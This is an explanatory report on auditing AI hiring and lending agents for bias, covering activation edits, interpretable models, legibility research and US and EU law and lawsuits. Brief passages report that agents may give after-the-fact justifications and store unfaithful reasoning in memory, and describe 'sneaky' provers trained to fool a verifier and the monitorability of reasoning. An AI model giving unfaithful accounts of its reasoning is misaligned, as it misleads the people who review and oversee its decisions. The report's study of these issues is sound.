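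In Karvonen and Marks's study, by contrast, instructions failed and an internal edit worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference may have several causes. Perhaps a few named features capture only part of what a model represents about race, while the difference between group averages captures anything that separates the groups linearly. Tripathy and Buckmann's results fit this explanation, because a sparse autoencoder found no clear race feature in their model, yet adding the difference between group averages changed its decisions. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may also be entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing it completely might also remove information that a doctor needs.

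### What an internal edit can miss

An edit based on averages can leave group information behind. Suppose half the women in a sample have an activation of 0 and half have 10, while all the men have 5. The averages are equal, so subtracting them gives no direction to remove, but an activation of 5 still identifies a man. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) checks for remaining information by training a new classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the edited activations. If the classifier succeeds, the edit has left information behind, but a failure doesn't rule this out, because a more powerful classifier might still succeed.

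A recruiting agent that favours northern postcodes, a proxy for race, may not need to represent race at all, so removing a race direction might not change its decisions. An edit that removed everything correlated with race might also remove legitimate information about where someone can work.

Most outside auditors can't run these tests on a commercial model because the vendor keeps the weights private. Testing an open-weight model instead is a poor substitute because the results may differ between models, as the opposite results for Gemma and Qwen show. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could give an auditor the necessary access. A vendor could also run the tests itself on cases the auditor chooses.

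### From one decision to a whole trajectory

No published study appears to follow a demographic cue through an agent's complete trajectory while checking both the agent's stated reasons and its internal activations. The bias experiments described here examine single decisions. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and reasons for using tools may be after-the-fact justifications, and that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory, where it may affect later steps.

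The closest work checks an agent's reasoning at each decision but doesn't vary a person's demographic group. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents play poker in a simulator that provides a correct action for every decision. The agents almost always acted on their stated conclusions, contradicting them in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The larger problem was in how they reached those conclusions. About a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret came from misapplying a rule the agent had stated correctly.

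A similar check could show whether the recruiting agent applies its own rules equally to men and women. If the agent writes that every candidate needs a certificate, an auditor could count how often it then waives the requirement for each sex. The auditor could replay those steps with the candidate's sex changed to see whether sex affects the waivers, then replay them again with the gender direction edited to see how much of that effect depends on the direction. The edit would not correct a candidate database that ranks women lower in its search results.

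## Whether explainable agents perform worse

An explainable recruiting agent might produce worse shortlists for several reasons. A simple formula for scoring candidates might predict job performance less well than a complex one. A language model trained to write reasoning that people can check might solve fewer problems. An agent limited to steps that someone can inspect might fail at tasks an unrestricted agent could finish. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of system.

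### Simple models for scoring people

Much hiring and lending software makes predictions from a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict for such data. She argues that when the columns have a clear meaning, simple models often predict about as well as models whose workings people can't follow.

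Cynthia Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a reoffending score that uses more than 130 facts about a defendant. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Florida to find three rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A simple model can still be unfair, but the unfairness is easier to find and debate. Anyone reading these rules can see that they treat young men and young women differently.

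COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its vendor published it. A better test was a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well as opaque ones.

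Rudin also argues that simplicity can improve accuracy in practice. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. Shorter forms would contain mistakes less often. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Her team gained more by using interpretable models to find and correct problems in the data.

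Finding a good simple model can be hard. CORELS looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin acknowledges that such searches can take a lot of computing and expertise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, so an employer would have to try several.

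### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If $F$ is the set of models under consideration, $L(f)$ is a model's error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy someone will accept, then *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the definition as

$$R(F, f^*, \epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

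If the best model misclassifies 20% of applicants and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the set includes every model with an error rate of up to 21%.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly the best accuracy, should include simple models. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance $\delta$, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If four separate balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) applies similar reasoning to fairness. Among many equally accurate models, one may treat groups more equally.

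The argument that a simple model can match a complex one assumes that many models predict about equally well and that each complex model has a simple one close to it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large sets of about equally good models to noise in the data, and says that problems with little noise may not have such large sets. Whether someone will reoffend or do well in a job is very uncertain, so many models may predict it about equally well. The argument is much weaker for replacing the language model that reads a CV or writes a search query, because no simple model is known to come close to it.

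### Where simple models fall behind

Some simple models cannot represent certain patterns. An additive model gives each fact a number of points and adds them up. Suppose an employer has offices in Lyon and Leeds, and candidates succeed only if they speak the local language. An additive model would have to score both correct pairings (French with Lyon, English with Leeds) above the cut-off and both incorrect ones below it. But the scores of the two correct pairings add up to the same total as those of the two incorrect ones, because each total includes both languages and both cities once. The model can therefore classify at most three of the four pairings correctly, whereas a decision tree with four leaves can classify them all correctly.

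How much accuracy is lost also depends on which models count as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets with a score that reaches 1 for perfect predictions. The better of a decision tree and logistic regression came within 0.05 of the best opaque model on five datasets, but fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. XNNTab, a neural network that makes its predictions from features its designers consider understandable, came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six datasets and fell short by 0.06 on the seventh. On some problems, someone who accepts only models that fit on a page would therefore give up much more accuracy than someone who also accepts XNNTab.

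Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. She defined the Rashomon set by comparison with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. *TabAbax* (2026) includes rankings from TabArena, a benchmark for predictions from tables. In one of these rankings, the lowest error on each dataset was, on average, 20.6% below that of carefully tuned boosted trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that this measure uses whichever method did best on each dataset, so it overstates what an employer would gain from any single method. Still, a simple model that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best available model. If the lowest error falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a simple model with an error of 0.10 is no longer in the Rashomon set.

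Rudin proposes that companies selling opaque models for important decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Buyers could then see the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for their own problem.

### Decision trees that imitate neural networks

An agent that acts over many steps needs a policy, a rule that determines its action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network. Researchers can train a decision tree or a short program to imitate it:

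1. They run the neural policy and record each situation and the action it takes.
2. They fit a small tree that predicts the action from the situation.
3. They let the tree act, which leads to new situations, including ones that follow from its mistakes.
4. They record what the neural policy would do in those situations, add this to the data and fit the tree again.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat several times in this method, which is called DAgger. Training only on the neural policy's own runs is called behaviour cloning. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 imitations for *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* and found that DAgger worked better than behaviour cloning. With behaviour cloning, a tree never learns to recover from a mistake that the neural policy wouldn't make.

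A decision tree that controls an agent can be easy to read. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a tree with four paths that balances a pole on a moving cart. One path moves the cart left if the pole is leaning left and turning further left.

Harder tasks have higher costs. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared neural policies with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average rewards:

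| Task | Neural policy | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better at landing than the neural policy, possibly because the neural policy had learned behavior that didn't work well in new situations. But the walking robot lost more than half its reward, even with a tree far too large for most people to read.

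They then removed the branches that the policy used least, unless this reduced the reward too much. In a version of the landing task with finer controls, the tree kept about 90% of the neural policy's reward with 1,024 leaves and 78% with 32. This method would be risky for an agent that judges people. A branch that handles an unusual kind of applicant might affect only 2% of cases, so removing it would barely change the average result, even if it harmed every one of those applicants.

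Imitating most of a policy's actions does not guarantee good results either. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained trees on two video games and the landing task. On the games, the trees kept at least 98.9% of the original reward wherever the comparison was informative. For one landing policy, a tree chose the same action 78% of the time but earned only 46% of the reward. A logistic regression chose the same action 73% of the time and earned almost twice the original reward. An auditor who replaced an agent with a readable imitation would therefore need to compare the results of the two as well as their actions.

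There is little evidence on whether people understand these policies. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would take in four situations from a video game. Each situation gave values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree begins by checking feature 13, so the participants may have used a different tree. The features also had no meaningful names. The published trees were shortened for readability, but the reported rewards came from the full trees.

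Kohler and colleagues estimated readability from a program's size and the time it took to choose an action. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree when measured by size. No type of policy was best on every task. None of their readable policies could solve Seaquest, a game in which each situation is described by 180 numbers. A language-model agent may have to deal with thousands of words, so success on simpler tasks is weak evidence that a tree could replace it.

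### The cost of reasoning that people can check

Training a language model only to give correct answers can make its reasoning harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. During training, the model's answers improved, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

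Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model (the prover) together with a much smaller one (the verifier). In each round, the verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions became training examples for the next verifier.

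By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and many more of the answers were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a difference known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

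Kim and Lee almost eliminated this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiment with a small model, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. They suggest that the earlier method may have done badly partly because the model could not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

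Having one model solve a problem and a second rewrite the solution suits mathematics, where a valid proof shows that an answer is correct however the solver found it, but a hiring decision has no such proof. Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful as long as it gives the same answer as the solver, so the second model's explanation for rejecting an applicant could count as faithful without mentioning the real cause.

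Newer results don't show a consistent trade-off between readable reasoning and performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied how informative models' reasoning is to someone monitoring them, and found only a weak and inconsistent relationship with performance. For Qwen3-4B, better performance went with less informative reasoning in mathematics but more informative reasoning in programming. However, one small model whose reasoning became highly informative lost substantial performance. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies define legible reasoning as reasoning that people can follow, and others as reasoning that lets a weaker model detect bad answers. This makes any losses in performance hard to compare across studies.

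### Language models built to be understood

Another approach is to simplify the model's internal workings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could perform a simple task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

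One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Another counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that long lists would make the average too small and cause mistakes. The model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding a model better can therefore reveal errors that testers might not think to look for.

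Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser made it easier to understand but worse at predicting code. Increasing the total size improved both interpretability and performance, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, but this work also uses small models. Employers can't currently buy a recruiting agent built this way.

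### Fixed workflows and free agents

A deployer can make an agent easier to inspect by limiting the steps it can take, without changing its model. A recruiting agent might have to run an approved search, open every file it finds and apply the same checklist to each candidate. This would prevent some of the problems in the earlier trace, such as reading only the first 40 of 200 files.

Whether such limits reduce success seems to depend on the task. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested Qwen3-Coder on reproducing research results, both with a fixed series of prompts and as an agent that could choose its own actions. The agents succeeded more often. Code can fail in ways nobody anticipated, and an agent can investigate the error and try something else.

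*ReUseIt* (2025) found the opposite on repetitive web tasks, such as tracking a product's price. Agents that followed a reusable workflow with built-in checks succeeded 86.5% of the time, more often than agents using the comparison methods. Users' responses also suggested that the checks made it easier to understand what the agent was doing and what had gone wrong. Of these studies, *ReUseIt* comes closest to measuring both success and ease of inspection, but it doesn't show how many errors an independent auditor would catch.

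*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) illustrates why a fair comparison is difficult. Its less restrictive instructions tell an agent to find the relevant data and produce a report. The more restrictive ones specify the records, tools, calculation method and report format. This leaves evidence that software can check, but it also gives the agent more help. If an agent did better with the more restrictive instructions, the extra information could be the reason.

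None of these studies compares free and restricted versions of a deployed agent that judges people, so nobody knows how much worse a hiring or lending agent would perform if it were restricted. People who favour free agents can reasonably argue that a checklist written in advance will handle some unexpected situations with applicants and employers badly. A free agent can also keep a complete log, and its deployer can still require it to use a simple, published formula for the final ranking. The best reply is that a restricted agent doesn't have to match a free agent's success rate if people catch more of its mistakes.

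### When a less successful agent makes fewer final errors

Suppose a free agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 92% of them right, while an inspectable agent gets 90% right. Reviewers examine every decision and correct the errors they notice, which is easier with the inspectable agent:

| | Free agent | Inspectable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 80 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 30% | 60% |
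| Errors caught | 24 | 60 |
| Errors remaining | 56 | 40 |

The inspectable agent makes 20 more errors but leaves 16 fewer uncorrected. If $e$ is an agent's error rate, $d$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $r$ the share of decisions they review, the final error rate is

$$e(1-rd)$$

With full review, the inspectable agent performs better if reviewers catch more than 44% of its errors. A deployer can't assume that reviewers will catch a larger share of an inspectable agent's errors, because a clear display can also create false confidence, as it did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

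The share of decisions reviewed matters just as much. If reviewers check a random 10% of decisions, about 78 errors remain with the free agent and 94 with the inspectable one. At these catch rates, the inspectable agent is the better choice only if reviewers check at least 56% of decisions. A large drop in accuracy is harder to make up. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, as in the mathematics experiment, reviewers would have to catch half of the less accurate model's errors just to match the more accurate model without review.

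Reviewers can also overrule correct decisions. If the inspectable design led them to overrule an extra 2% of the agent's 900 correct decisions, it would add 18 errors and cancel the benefit.

Suppose each correction costs \$20 and the inspectable agent costs \$1 more to review per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, correcting 36 more errors costs \$720 and the extra review costs \$1,000, so preventing 16 errors costs \$1,720. This is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than \$107.50 of harm. Wrongly rejecting someone for a job could easily do that much harm, but most of it falls on the applicant, so an employer that counts only its own losses may choose the free agent.

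The total number of uncaught errors can also fall while the number about one group rises. Suppose half of each agent's errors concern women, and reviewers catch 30% of the free agent's errors about either sex, which leaves 28 about women. With the inspectable agent, reviewers might catch 80% of the errors about men but only 40% of those about women, perhaps because the reviewers share the assumptions behind the errors about women. The total still falls from 56 to 40, but the number about women rises from 28 to 30.

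## Published audits, legal duties and court cases

An employer that considers only its own losses has little reason to pay for an audit or for an agent that people can inspect. Some governments therefore require audits and explanations, and people who think a system has treated them unfairly can sue. The resulting audit summaries, court filings and rulings are public, so anyone can use them as evidence.

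### What New York City requires

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer there may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

The city's rules prescribe the calculation. If a tool selects people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

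$$\text{scoring rate}_g = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ who scored above the median of the whole sample}}{\text{members of } g \text{ whom the tool scored}}$$

The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring group. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure.

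Using the median can hide what happens to the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the scores predict job performance. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules let employers pool their records in some circumstances. Pooled figures made the pymetrics tool look acceptable even though many individual positions had adverse impact.

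The audit's main weakness for agents is its narrow scope. Galdón-Clavell points out that the law doesn't require an assessment of the wider hiring process around a tool. A company using the recruiting agent could have the agent's final ranking audited and disclose nothing about the search that selected the candidates. The company might not need an audit at all, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

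### Why nearly every published audit passes

In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5%. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as finding that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. That can't be a share of 18 reports, since 17 out of 18 is 94%, so it may count individual tools or ratios.

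Neither figure shows how many employers broke the law. Someone who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

The 96% pass rate is also weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish. Suppose 1,000 employers commission audits and 600 of them pass. If 8% of those that pass and 0.5% of those that fail publish their results, the public sees 48 passing audits and 2 failing ones. As in the study, 5% of employers have published and 96% of the published audits are passes, although the true pass rate is 60%. Many other true pass rates could produce the same two figures.

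Publication is compulsory for covered tools, but weak enforcement has made it close to voluntary. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted separately (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A year of daily violations could therefore cost over $500,000, but only if they are detected. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible and called its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits superficially. It found one violation among 32 companies it had checked, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

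It is unclear how much has changed since. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) reports that the department began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has issued its first fines, but names no employer that paid one. Mills's late November article mentions only a commitment to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Disparate impact in federal and state law

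A poor impact ratio matters in court mainly because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group, even unintentionally. The US government now opposes this doctrine. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the withdrawal of the hiring guidelines followed.

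These steps limit what federal agencies will do, but they don't repeal the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states said in joint guidance that the doctrine remains valid under state and federal law.

The federal government has also opposed a state law in court. Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and the AI company xAI challenged it. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, the company argued that requiring AI systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and the court suspended enforcement in April 2026. Colorado replaced the act with a new one in May.

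Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but an employer that has tested its tool can still lose.

California regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated decisions (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). The state's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a dispute and require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years. The record-keeping rule may help auditors more, because they can't compute selection rates or replay a decision without old records.

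### Duties to explain a decision

If an agent takes twenty steps and then turns someone down, the law that applies determines what the deployer must tell that person. An explanation that satisfies one law may not satisfy another.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For hiring systems, the article gives the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A vendor might therefore argue that logging each step's output is enough, though such a log would leave out the inputs an auditor needs.

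Article 13 requires vendors to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Where appropriate, this includes how well the system performs for particular groups. Such a right could have helped Barcelona's employment service when its vendor withheld the matching logic. Useful documentation for an agent would describe which tools the agent can call, what it stores in memory and how its results differ between groups. The article doesn't entitle applicants to this information.

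Article 86 gives applicants themselves a right to an explanation. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the "main elements" of the decision were. A short account drawn from the execution trace could meet this requirement, but a feature attribution for the final ranking could not. The account might tell a rejected accountant that the agent searched within 10 km of the office, opened the first 40 of 200 files and never reached hers, and that the recruiter approved the agent's list unchanged. It is less certain whether someone the search missed entirely counts as the subject of a decision, and that person may never learn that one was made.

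Galdón-Clavell reports that a May 2026 agreement moved the compliance deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, people in the EU must rely mostly on older law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company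 claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Under this ruling, a deployer can't comply by handing over a twenty-step trace. It could offer a counterfactual explanation, but would have to rerun the whole agent, not just the final ranking, to check that it was true. Because an agent's results vary between runs, the accurate answer is a pair of probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the accountant reaches the shortlist with her present address and a 60% chance with one nearer the office. Estimating each probability to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 complete runs on a copy of the candidate database as it was at the time.

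The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, a limit that Article 86 lacks. A deployer may therefore argue that the right does not apply because a recruiter approved the shortlist. The court weakened that defence in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. California's privacy regulations will create a comparable right to information from January 2027, for systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement.

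In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary suggests how to find the reasons when a lender uses a points system. For each factor $j$, the lender subtracts the applicant's points $s_j$ from the average $\bar s_j$ among people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls $\bar s_j - s_j$:

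| Factor | Average among people who just passed | Refused applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Payment history | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 14 | 1 |

Here the main reason is income. The method works because the points add up to the decision. A language-model agent assigns no points, so a lender might instead copy the reasons the model wrote. Those reasons may not meet the commentary's requirement to describe the factors the lender actually considered. In the earlier example of the janitor's loan, a notice that cited an implausible income would match the model's text but leave out ethnicity. The lender could check the notice by changing one factor at a time and rerunning the agent. It would also need the trace to tell whether "insufficient income" means that the applicant earns too little or that the agent misread her payslip at step 6.

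An explanation of one refusal doesn't show how a system treats groups. People who suspect discrimination often have to sue to get the records that would show it.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched case is against Workday, which supplies recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Some rejections came within hours. Other plaintiffs have since joined him, and the suit now alleges discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

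The software at issue matches CVs to vacancies, measures how well applications fit, and finds past applicants for recruiters. None of the rulings turns on whether it is an agent. They have decided which claims may proceed, and no court has found that the software discriminates:

| Date | What the court decided | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The disparate impact claims could proceed, but not the claims of intentional discrimination | That the software disadvantages any group |
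| May 2025 | Other applicants aged 40 or over could join the age claim | That the software assessed those applicants |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law, and a claim about signs of disability, could proceed | That the software uses such signs |

The May 2025 decision required little evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a low bar.

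In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday could be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. Other vendors whose agents carry out most of the hiring process might face the same argument.

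The ruling also let a claim about proxies proceed. One plaintiff alleges that hiring software can infer illness from patterns such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives gaps in employment as another example. The judge dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants for procedural reasons, without deciding whether it was true. Workday calls the allegations false. It says that its technology considers only job qualifications, that its tools make no hiring decisions, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

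The plaintiffs say Mobley's CV could also have revealed his race by proxy, because it names Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Language models in the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks responded to cues of this kind, but that is not evidence about Workday's software.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

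### What litigation can reveal

Even before a verdict, the Workday case has brought out information that the company's customers and applicants lacked. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put applications through the software in 2024 at more than 356 million, and job offers at more than 27 million. By those figures, about 7.6% of applications led to an offer. If 100 applications each had that chance independently, someone would be rejected every time with probability

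$$(1-0.076)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or about 1 in 2,700. Among a million such people, about 370 would have Mobley's experience by chance, and the real number would be higher because some applicants are weaker than others or apply for more competitive jobs. A long run of rejections is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of bias by itself.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument in the November filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000 people. Each employer chooses which features to switch on. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that applicants to both groups report the same outcomes: rejection or silence.

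That comparison is weak evidence in Workday's favour. People who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, whichever features an employer used. A better test would compare each group's selection rates at the same employers before and after they enabled a feature, with employers that never enabled it as a control. The argument about who was scored is stronger. Without logs of which applications a feature processed, neither side can establish whom it affected.

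Workday also says that the records handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation dates, but many older applicants leave them off their CVs.

Courts can order companies to disclose material that an outside auditor rarely sees, such as a vendor's internal bias tests, its customers' settings and its past decisions. The public may still not see it, since courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential. Most lawsuits also settle before a court decides whether the allegations are true.

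### Kistler v. Eightfold

The plaintiffs in a second case seek access to information and don't allege discrimination. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold AI collects data about job applicants from sources such as social media and runs it through its own language model. They also allege that the company then scores each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications.

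The plaintiffs argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that runs background checks. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 would then entitle applicants to see their reports and dispute mistakes. Employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

The case against Eightfold began in a California state court in January 2026 and is now in federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April. Its main argument is that it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A central factual dispute is therefore whether Eightfold adds data from elsewhere. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published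 guidance favourable to the plaintiffs' theory in 2024, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants would get a copy of the report, which would show what a system had recorded about them but not how each item affected the decision. This could still be useful when an agent has memory. In the earlier trace, the recruiting agent saved the note "Candidate 17 is not certified" because the candidate hadn't answered a message. If she saw the note before the employer rejected her, she could correct it without anyone having to prove how much it had affected her evaluation.

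### What agent developers publish

Developers of general-purpose agents publish much less about bias than about other risks. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents and found that 25 had no disclosed internal safety results and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. These counts cover safety in general, so even fewer agents may have published tests for discrimination.

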